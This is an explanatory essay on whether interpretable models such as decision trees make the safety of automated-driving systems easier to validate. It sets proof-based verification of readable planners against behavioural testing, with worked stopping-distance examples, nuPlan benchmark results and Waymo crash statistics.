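# Whether intrinsically interpretable models show a clear causal link from input to output that allows safety validation in automated driving

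## What the claim says and what its terms mean

An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, has its own structure that a person can read and follow from input to output. Engineers call a neural network with millions of learned parameters opaque, or a black box, because they can run and inspect it but nobody can follow its computation. Automated driving depends on such networks, largely because they handle camera images better than earlier methods did. Their opacity makes it harder to show that a vehicle is safe, so some researchers would use interpretable models wherever they can.

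Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 84 publications in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. They write that interpretable algorithms "provide a clear causal link between the input and the output", and that this link "may enable safety validation". They present safety validation as a possibility, and their claim is about the algorithm, which is usually one component of a vehicle.

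They define an algorithm as "interpretable by design" if its design reveals the explicit causal relationship between its inputs and outputs. The first half of the claim, that these models show a clear causal link, is therefore true by definition. It remains open which driving systems meet the definition and whether meeting it helps anyone validate them. The review's category is looser than the definition, because it includes several perception methods that are neural networks trained so that their internal variables correspond to human concepts. One of them detects sun glare and comes with a heat map of the glare region, although the review warns that heat maps can be fragile and unreliable.

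The review also distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable", which people often use interchangeably. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the causal process behind it, so interpretability depends partly on the user. A system is explainable if it delivers an explanation alongside its output, and that explanation may not reflect what produced the decision. For example, a network that brakes and displays "pedestrian ahead" is explainable even if the pedestrian had nothing to do with the braking. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) makes the same contrast in terms of faithfulness: a transparent system's explanations are faithful by design, while developers may tune an explanation added afterwards to be persuasive.

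Traceability, the most demanding of the three, requires that an external auditor be able to follow the causal chain through the full decision-making process. Kuznietsov and colleagues write that any system relying on a black box is not traceable, and that even a system made only of readable parts can fall short if the parts are large enough. So a car whose fully readable planner relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians is not traceable by the review's definition.

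### The parts of a driving system

Engineers usually divide the driving task into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of where the vehicle and other road users are and what the signs and markings mean. Planning and prediction estimates how the other road users will move and sets the vehicle's route, its manoeuvres (such as giving way or changing lane) and its exact path. Control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

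A modular driving system keeps these parts separate and joins them by defined interfaces, such as a list of detected objects with positions and speeds. Zablocki and colleagues trace the design through two winners of contests run by DARPA, the American defence research agency: Stanley, which crossed 142 miles of desert in 2005, and Boss, which drove 97 km in an urban setting in 2007. People can inspect the interfaces when something goes wrong. But engineers choose the intermediate descriptions by hand, with no proof that these are the best ones for driving, and an error in one module passes into the next.

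An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this with a single trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to controls. Developers can then optimise the whole system at once, but they lose the intermediate points where a person could inspect its working. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no end-to-end method that fit their interpretable-by-design category. In their survey, the claim therefore applies to modular systems, and mainly to the planner, where nearly all the purely symbolic methods are used.

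Four kinds of transparent model recur in the review. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input (such as "is the gap under 30 metres?"), and the final branch gives the output. A rule set consists of if-then statements. One traffic-sign classifier in the review extracts features such as colour and shape, then applies rules it has learned over them. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities. The program fills in what it has observed and computes how likely the remaining variables are, such as whether a pedestrian means to cross. Tree search over manoeuvres simulates sequences of named actions, scores the outcomes and picks the best, which leaves a shallow tree of alternatives to inspect. Its output can be no better than the forecasts it uses of what other vehicles will do. Bayesian networks similarly depend on the experts who draw them, whose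 mistakes about cause and effect become part of the model.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Safety validation gathers evidence that the system, as specified and built, is acceptably safe in its intended use. If the specification is wrong, a system can pass verification and still be unsafe.

Suppose a planner has a single rule, which is to brake hard if the gap to an obstacle ahead is under 30 metres and otherwise hold speed. An engineer can verify the program against that rule in minutes. On a wet road at 60 km/h, the car can slow by perhaps 5 metres per second every second, and suppose the brakes take half a second to act. The car travels about 8 metres during the delay and another 28 while braking. That total of 36 metres is longer than the 30-metre gap, so the car hits the obstacle even though the program follows its rule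 correctly.

Validation is the harder job because no specification covers everything that can happen on a road. Zablocki and colleagues point out that engineers cannot list and test every situation a driving model may meet, and that even saying what requirements a neural network should satisfy is difficult. Carmakers narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They still have to define "acceptably safe" within that domain. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, calls for quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard.

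Regulators have recently specified more precisely what validation involves. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. A companion proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing, monitoring after deployment, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. A readable planner could supply some of the evidence for a safety case, but hardly all of it.

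### What a causal link in a model is

"Causal" is defined here in terms of intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value to see what changes as a result. The model is a function f, and its input is a list of values x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Changing one value, xᵢ, and keeping the rest the same gives a new list, x′. If f(x′) differs from f(x), then xᵢ has a causal link to the output, at least for those values.

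The braking rule's inputs are the gap and the car's speed. At 60 km/h, the rule holds speed when the gap is 45 metres and brakes when it is 25 metres, so the gap has a causal link to the output. Changing the speed never changes the output, whatever the gap. Someone who knows that stopping distance grows with speed will spot this defect on reading the rule. This example shows the claim at its best, because the reader can find the defect without a crash or a test drive, though she needs some physics that the rule does not contain.

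Finding out which inputs affect a model's output requires changing the inputs, not just observing the model as it runs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs always agree, so the second predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it alone has no effect. This difference affects real explanation tools. Shapley values, a popular method, divide an output among the inputs by their average contributions. When both inputs are 1, the second input gets 1/4 if the averages are conditioned on the observed values, and 0 if they are based on interventions. In driving, the brake lights of the car ahead and a shrinking gap occur together often enough that a model could seem to respond to one when it uses only the other.

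By this definition, every deterministic program has a causal link from any input that can alter its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), crediting the philosopher Thomas Icard, states that any program or algorithm can be represented as a causal model. This includes neural networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, notes that "the compute graph is the causal graph", meaning that each unit's value follows from the units that feed it, and an experimenter can overwrite any unit and recompute those that depend on it.

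The claim in the review must therefore be that transparency makes the causal link readable, since opaque models have such a link too. This claim is weaker but still substantial. An engineer can read the braking rule and know its output for every gap under 30 metres, whereas probing a network reveals its output only for the inputs tried, and the rest has to be inferred or proved. Camera input makes probing less informative, because a two-megapixel colour image consists of about six million numbers, none of which is the gap to the obstacle. Changing one of those numbers is a valid intervention, but an engineer learns almost nothing from it about how the network responds to pedestrians.

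### Causes in the model and causes on the road

A cause on the road is something in the traffic scene that makes an action safe or unsafe, whether or not the model uses it. Janzing and colleagues use one symbol for an object's true feature and another for the value given to the algorithm, and their causal statements concern only the value given to the algorithm. If a detector reports 45 metres when the obstacle is 25 metres away, the planner's output is based on the 45.

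*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the "model intervention effect" of a feature as the change in the predicted probability of an outcome when that feature goes from 0 to 1 and all the others stay fixed. The paper shows why a non-zero effect does not prove that the feature causes the outcome in the real world. For example, a model trained on ice-cream sales and drownings will predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

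They also prove that the two kinds of cause coincide under four conditions. The data must reflect the true causal structure, with every independence in one matching an independence in the other. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly. No relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. Under those conditions, a feature has a non-zero average effect in the model if and only if it is a direct cause in the world. These are strong conditions for driving records, since a human driver may brake for something that no sensor logged. None of them requires the model to be readable. A decision tree and a deep network trained on the same flawed records can both learn the same false cause, though someone reading the tree might notice it.

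Safety engineers need to trace a causal chain from road conditions through the model to its effects outside the model. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) quote such a chain in *Output Type Before Quality*. It comes from ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles, which was still a draft when Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote. A triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. The researchers, all employees of the chipmaker NVIDIA, derive 19 criteria from four safety publications and ask which kinds of explanation could satisfy them in principle. By their own scoring, causal methods have a clear advantage in identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents, but no clear advantage in verifying a model. They acknowledge that reading "causal" in the interventional sense is their interpretation of the standards.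 They also stress that evidence of the right type can still have the wrong content, as when a causal diagram contains false arrows.

### The steps inside the claim

For a transparent model to make a driving system's safety easier to validate through its causal link, five things have to hold.

1. The link is readable. A person can follow the model from the values it receives to the action it returns.
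2. It starts at the sensors. No opaque component sits between the camera and the first value that the reader can name.
3. It follows real causes. What moves the model's output is what makes the action safe or unsafe on the road, and not a signal that merely accompanied the right action in the training data (an error that researchers call causal confusion).
4. Someone can check it. A person or a program can examine the model at the size that real driving requires.
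5. The check bears on the safety of the whole vehicle, with its sensors, its brakes and the people around it.

The braking rule is readable and easy to check, which was enough to verify it. But the rule gets its gap value from elsewhere and ignores speed, so the car would have been just as dangerous even with a proof that the code matches the rule. The weaker claim that transparency helps engineers verify a component requires only readability and a feasible check, while safety validation requires everything on the list.

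Researchers disagree about how to validate driving systems. Some, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Kuznietsov and colleagues cite, prefer inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In driving, this means validating a model by reading it and proving that it has certain properties. Others would validate a system by its behaviour in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, whether or not anyone can read its models. A third group would keep the opaque network and test for causes inside it by intervention. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) takes a similar approach. It links learned concepts within end-to-end driving models to the models' prediction scores and finds that correlations without causal coherence often affect the predictions.

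## The case for validating transparent models by reading and proving

Developers who want to show why a neural network acted as it did usually keep the network and attach an explanation to it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this is a mistake when the stakes are high. Most of her examples come from criminal justice, medicine and power grids, but her main objection concerns what an explanation is, so it applies to cars too.

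### The trouble with explanations

Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that someone builds afterwards to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. If this copy matched the original on every input, people could use the readable copy instead. So if they still need the original, the copy must be wrong on some inputs. A copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and its readers cannot tell which inputs those are.

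A copy can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin answers that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the copy has a causal link from race to the score that the original lacks. An engineer who fits a readable copy to a driving network could make the same mistake with the brake lights and shrinking gap in the earlier example.

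Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, but they don't show how the network uses those parts. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Rudin's remedy is to restrict the form of the model from the start, for example to a short list of rules, so that people can read what the model itself computes. The model may still be wrong about the world, which Rudin treats as a separate question. Kuznietsov and colleagues reach a similar view of driving systems. In their comparison of methods, readable copies of opaque models cannot give formal guarantees of safety, but engineers may be able to verify formal safety claims about an algorithm that is interpretable by design.

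### Proving that a braking rule is safe

Suppose a car whose planner is a decision tree runs into a stationary lorry. The car's log records the tree's inputs, which lead down exactly one path to one leaf, the end point that gives the output. An engineer can read the conditions on that path and change the one at fault. Inputs that reach other leaves keep their old outputs. Retraining a network to fix one failure is riskier because it changes parameters that also affect the outputs for many other inputs, and the engineer then has to test those inputs again.

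She can also look for faults before any crash. Say the tree takes two inputs, the gap g to whatever is ahead and the closing speed v, which is how fast that gap shrinks. One leaf reads: do not brake if the gap is at least 40 m and the closing speed is at most 20 m/s (72 km/h). The property to prove is that whenever this leaf applies, the car still has room to stop. The distance it needs is

D(v) = v²/(2a) + vt

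where a is the braking deceleration and t is the delay before the brakes act. The first term is the distance covered while braking and the second is the distance covered during the delay. With a = 6 m/s² and t = 0.5 s, this becomes D(v) = v²/12 + v/2.

The leaf is safe if D(v) ≤ g for every pair of values that reaches it. There are infinitely many such pairs, but the engineer needs to check only one. D(v) rises with v because its slope, v/6 + 1/2, is positive at every speed. The hardest case is therefore the highest speed and smallest gap the leaf allows, 20 m/s and 40 m. The car needs 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 m at that speed but has only 40 m, so the leaf is unsafe.

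Raising the threshold to 44 m repairs it, because every gap that reaches the leaf is then longer than 43.3 m. The engineer could instead keep the 40 m threshold and lower the speed limit in the leaf to 19 m/s, at which the car needs 39.6 m. That would not affect slow approaches, which were never dangerous. Either way, she knows the result for every input to the leaf without running the car.

Random testing could easily have missed this fault. The unsafe cases all have closing speeds above 19.1 m/s and gaps under 43.3 m. If a tester draws cases at random, with speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and gaps from 40 to 100 m, only about one in 800 is unsafe, so the chance that 100 cases all pass is nearly nine in ten. A good tester would also try the corners, but corners are harder to find in a model that nobody can read. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) similarly supports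 proofs about learned controllers on the grounds that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions.

For a tree with many inputs, engineers search with a program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. They write the tree as a set of logical conditions, and the solver looks for an input that breaks the property. It either returns such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

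### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only for the numbers used in it. On the wet road in the earlier example, where the car slows by 5 m/s every second, it needs 50 m to stop and the repaired leaf is unsafe again. Choosing the right deceleration is a real problem for developers. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, took two existing planners whose emergency brake slowed the car at 4.05 m/s² and raised the deceleration to 8.0 m/s². The original 40 m leaf would have been safe at 8.0 m/s², with 5 m to spare, but even the repaired leaf falls 15 m short at 4.05 m/s².

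The half-second delay must also cover the wait until the tree next runs. If the tree runs ten times a second and the half-second covers only the brakes, the gap can shrink by another 2 m before the car reacts, so the threshold must be at least 45.3 m.

A more serious assumption is that whatever is ahead keeps its speed. If the car is doing 30 m/s behind a van doing 10 m/s, and the van brakes to a halt at 6 m/s², the van stops in 8.3 m and the car in 90 m. The car therefore needs a gap of almost 82 m, even though the closing speed was within the leaf's limit when the van began to brake. The tree would need the van's speed as another input, since no small change to the threshold would fix this.

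Finally, the proof assumes that the measured gap and speed are correct. The repaired leaf has a margin of about 0.7 m, so a detector error that places an obstacle one metre too far away exceeds it.

Supporters can fairly reply that the assumptions are at least written down. An engineer who distrusts them can put more pessimistic values into the same proof. With braking at 5 m/s², an extra tenth of a second between decisions and a gap error of up to one metre, the threshold becomes 50 + 2 + 1 = 53 m. She can find out whether those values are pessimistic enough only by measuring the roads, brakes and sensors.

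### Trees that researchers have verified

An engineer can write the braking tree by hand, but harder tasks need a learned tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to copy a neural network. The network is first trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. VIPER then trains the tree in rounds. In each round, the current tree performs the task, the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation, and a standard method fits a new tree to all the examples so far. VIPER gives most weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose the most reward, which keeps the trees small. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

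Unlike the copies that Rudin warns against, this tree doesn't have to describe the network faithfully, because Bastani and colleagues discard the network and let the tree play.

Their clearest proof is for a simplified Pong in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball off the floor. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and achieved a perfect score over 50 trial runs. The researchers then tried to prove that it never loses. They wrote the tree and the motion of the ball as linear conditions and checked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the tree never loses. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle wavers and may miss it. The researchers traced the miss to a region where the tree made a clearly poor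 choice, and added one node at the top to handle it. When they ran the proof again, the solver found no counterexample. Each check took under five seconds.

This follows the same steps as the braking example, including the repair, but on a learned model. However, the original network did not lose from that starting position, so copying it into a tree seems to have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the network loses from some other position.

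They also measured how far an input can move before the chosen action changes. This took under three seconds per situation for the 769-node tree. They ran Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, on a separately trained network in the same five situations. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison used 2018 tools for networks, so the size of the gap may have changed.

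None of these tasks involves driving, and the proofs depended on conditions that do not hold in traffic. The researchers had exact equations of motion for the simplified game but not for the original Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the larger tree always wins there. Nobody has exact equations for how other drivers will behave. The trees also received positions and speeds as numbers, not camera images.

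VIPER also shows that a tree can be provable without being readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the rules behind a single action of a VIPER tree, but that people cannot work through the deep trees. A solver can handle some models that are too large for a person to read, although its work also grows with the size of the model.

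*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to driving. A car about to cross a junction has to estimate where the other vehicles are heading. GRIT does this using decision trees with nine features, such as a vehicle's speed, its angle in the lane and whether it is in the correct lane for a given exit. Each branch multiplies the likelihood of that exit by a weight. A person can check this reasoning against common sense. In one tree for going straight on, for example, the likelihood starts at 0.5. Being in the correct lane multiplies it by 1.97, and pointing slightly to the left multiplies it by 0.30, giving about 0.29.

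The researchers tested GRIT on drone recordings of three German junctions and a roundabout. A recurrent neural network had the highest accuracy overall. GRIT was nearly as accurate at two of the junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout.

One property they tried to prove was a causal link in the sense defined earlier. If only the "correct lane" feature for an exit changes from false to true, the likelihood of that exit should not fall. The solver proved this for 43 of the 47 trees, for every combination of the other features, taking an average of 65 milliseconds per tree and property. Another property concerned a vehicle that has stopped with no stationary vehicle ahead of it. An oncoming car blocking its way to an exit could explain the stop, so the car's presence should not make that exit less likely. This property held for 44 of the 47 trees.

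Failed proofs are also informative. At one junction, Brewitt and colleagues expected the tree to give "straight on" as the most probable goal for any vehicle in the lane for going straight on. The solver found an exception, a vehicle 78 m from that goal that was slowing down and pointing slightly left. They accepted the tree's output, since such a vehicle is probably going to turn, and instead proved a weaker property, that the probability of going straight on never drops below 0.2 in that lane.

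That response was sensible, but it shows a difficulty with using proof to validate safety. When a check fails, someone has to decide whether the model or the property is wrong, because the solver cannot determine this. If engineers may revise a property whenever a counterexample looks reasonable, passing the check is weaker evidence than it first appears. The properties also concern predictions about other vehicles, so proving them does not show that a car using GRIT will avoid a collision. In addition, each tree is specific to one site, where the researchers had marked the possible goals by hand.

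Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a lane-change system by Schmidt and colleagues that is closer to controlling a car. Like VIPER, it trains a decision tree to imitate a driving policy, which in this case was itself trained under safety constraints. The tree then helps monitor motion planning. Kuznietsov and colleagues accept that the tree is verifiable and easy to read, but note that it was evaluated only on lane-change decisions.

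*Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023), a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, describes a lane-change detector with two stages. Neural networks called autoencoders first reconstruct signals recorded in traffic, and a large reconstruction error indicates something unusual. Explicit rules then use the errors to decide whether a vehicle is changing lane. An engineer can read those rules and set their threshold, which trades overall accuracy against early detection, but she cannot read the networks that produce the errors.

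De Candido offers this design as one of several safety arguments, alongside evidence about the training data and the features that networks learn. His comparison of two public sets of highway recordings gives good reason not to rely on the design alone. He found that differences between the sets cut the accuracy of learned driving functions by up to 70%. Readable rules would not have prevented that if their inputs came from networks affected in the same way.

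Work on verifiable symbolic controllers continues, for example in *VESPA* (2026), which is about safe reinforcement learning. In driving, GRIT and the lane-change tree still appear to be among the closest published examples of such controllers, but neither steers a car through ordinary traffic.

### Whether readable planners drive worse

A common objection is that simple models perform worse, so a carmaker that insists on readability gives up safety elsewhere. A planner that provably never hits anything is also useless if it achieves this by keeping the car parked.

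Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Where data are structured and their features are meaningful, she finds little difference in performance between deep networks and much simpler models. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team benefited more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

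A list of vehicles with their positions and speeds meets Rudin's condition about structured data, but a camera image does not. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can still build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her argument therefore gives good reason to expect that a readable planner can compete if another system has already identified what is on the road.

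Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested almost exactly that in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator gives the planner the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping clear of other vehicles. Causing a collision usually reduces it to zero. In one version of the test, the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements, and in the other it reacts to the car.

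One of the planners, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is more than twenty years old and fits on one line. It sets the car's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where a is here the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the desired gap. The exponent δ controls how sharply the car eases off as it nears its target speed. Anyone can see from the formula that a shorter gap means less acceleration and eventually braking. IDM scored 76 with recorded traffic and 77 with reacting traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72.

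The researchers then extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane, and forecasts that everyone else will continue at constant velocity. It simulates and scores each candidate, then drives the best one, or brakes hard if that one would lead to a collision within two seconds. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92.

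A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a small neural network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The network adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the simulator steers by the first two seconds, so PDM-Closed's rules controlled the driving. The network raised a separate score for forecasting what a human driver would have done.

These results show that rules can compete, but the test suited PDM-Closed. The planner cannot change lanes, and its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own. nuPlan's reactive traffic runs on IDM, the same model that generates PDM-Closed's candidates, and Dauner and colleagues themselves call that traffic unrealistically passive. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced it with more realistic and interactive traffic, the rule-based planners' scores fell.

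PDM-Closed is also harder to reason about than a braking tree. A person can read each step but can't tell directly from the inputs what the planner will do, because the action depends on 15 simulations and a weighted score. Although PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner that best answers the performance objection, Dauner and colleagues validated it by its behaviour on benchmarks, not with a proof.

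Learned planners have since caught up on the standard scenarios. Le Large and colleagues list scores for Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and for interPlan, which focuses on unusual, highly interactive situations.

| Planner | Type | Val14, recorded traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
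| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | Learned plus rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Learned plus rules | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW, a closed-source learned planner, now slightly outperforms PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, but systems that combine learning with rules score highest. Every planner does badly on interPlan, where PDM-Closed still scores higher than the two purely learned planners with reported results. Some of PDM-Closed's weakness in unusual situations may be specific to its design. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes part of it to the planner's fixed structure, and reports that a planner with dynamic replanning does significantly better than both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

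The hybrids suggest that readable rules can also supervise an opaque planner. In Mosaic, PDM-Closed and the learned FlowDrive planner each propose a path. A simple check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, a written formula scores the rest, and the car makes an emergency stop if neither path passes. At-fault collisions fell from 25 with either planner alone to 16. Engineers can see which planner's path the car took and why the system rejected the other, but not why the network proposed its path. Any proof about such a system would have to be about the check, which relies on the same constant-velocity forecasts as PDM-Closed.

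How a hybrid planner divides driving between rules and a learned network affects validation. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed drives until all its candidate trajectories score zero, because each would crash, leave the road or make no progress. A learned controller then takes over. The rules therefore handle routine traffic, while the network handles the situations they could not solve, where an engineer would most want to be able to read the planner.

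All the nuPlan results assume perfect perception, which no real car has. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners without that assumption. It used UniAD, an end-to-end driving model whose internal stages output detected objects, forecasts of their movement and a map of the drivable area. Look kept those stages unchanged and replaced only the learned planner, trying sixteen hand-written ones in turn. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars, some of which steer straight at the vehicle.

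Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best searches for a path that the car can physically follow and then optimises the car's movement along that path. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best hand-written planner hit it 13 times. There was no improvement against cars that steered at the vehicle. All sixteen collided less often per step driven, but most also drove more slowly and covered less of the route. One learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the sixteen.

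Swapping the planner also helped to trace failures. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception. Look concludes that UniAD's planner caused those 31 crashes. Separate parts with readable interfaces make this kind of diagnosis possible, even when the perception stage is a neural network. However, swapping the planner did not make the car safe, as the best hand-written planner scored only 13 out of 100 in the hardest group of scenarios.

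## The case for validating driving systems by their behaviour

Dauner and colleagues judged even their rule-based planner by how it drove in a simulator. Some engineers and philosophers would judge every driving system this way, because they think safety is about what the vehicle does. A car with readable code is no safer for a pedestrian than an opaque one that stops just as reliably. Driving examiners also judge people by how they drive, without knowing how their brains work.

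### Reliability without explanation

The philosophical defence of this view draws mainly on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Some treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

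*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper on machine learning in healthcare, calls this position reliabilism and describes the main argument for it as one of consistency. If regulators approve a drug because trials show that it works, they should judge a machine-learning model by the same standard of evidence, which means accepting some opacity. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that nobody has adequately explained what "interpretability" means, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Making it the goal rules out other ways of achieving those ends. In driving, the aim is fewer and milder crashes, which engineers can measure.

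The comparison with medicine holds only in part. Doctors depend on trials because they understand much of the body poorly, but structural engineers understand bridges well enough to calculate whether one will stand, without building many and counting the collapses. Driving resembles both fields. A car's stopping distance follows from known physics, so a proof like the one about the braking tree is worth having. But no comparable theory predicts what a cyclist or a tired lorry driver will do, so in those cases measured results are better evidence than a plausible rule.

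Drug trials also assign patients to treatments at random. Driverless fleets operate on streets that their owners choose, so anyone who compares them with human drivers has to correct for differences in where they drive.

### How many miles a low crash rate takes

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). If this probability is 5%, a clean record over n miles would be surprising for any vehicle whose true rate is λ or higher, so testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 and solving for n gives

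n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used an almost identical formula to calculate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. With λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could demonstrate a lower injury rate in 3.9 million miles, or about two months.

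These distances apply only if the fleet has a perfect record, and driving them would show only that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. That would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Testers would need to observe many deaths to reliably distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

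*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters most for very safe vehicles. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have about a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it might show that it is safer than human drivers without driving billions of miles. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

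Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before vehicles go on sale. They recommend supplementing it with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios, pilot studies and mathematical analysis. Mathematical analysis is close to what supporters of readable models propose, so they too can cite the limits of test-driving to support their case.

### The record of a driverless fleet

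When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's experimental cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. The project later became Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the following comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes regardless of fault.

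| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the Waymo crash counts implied by the published figures (about three, 183 and 80), assuming the human rates are exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

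The human rates come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, about 32% of the total. It doesn't adjust the rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

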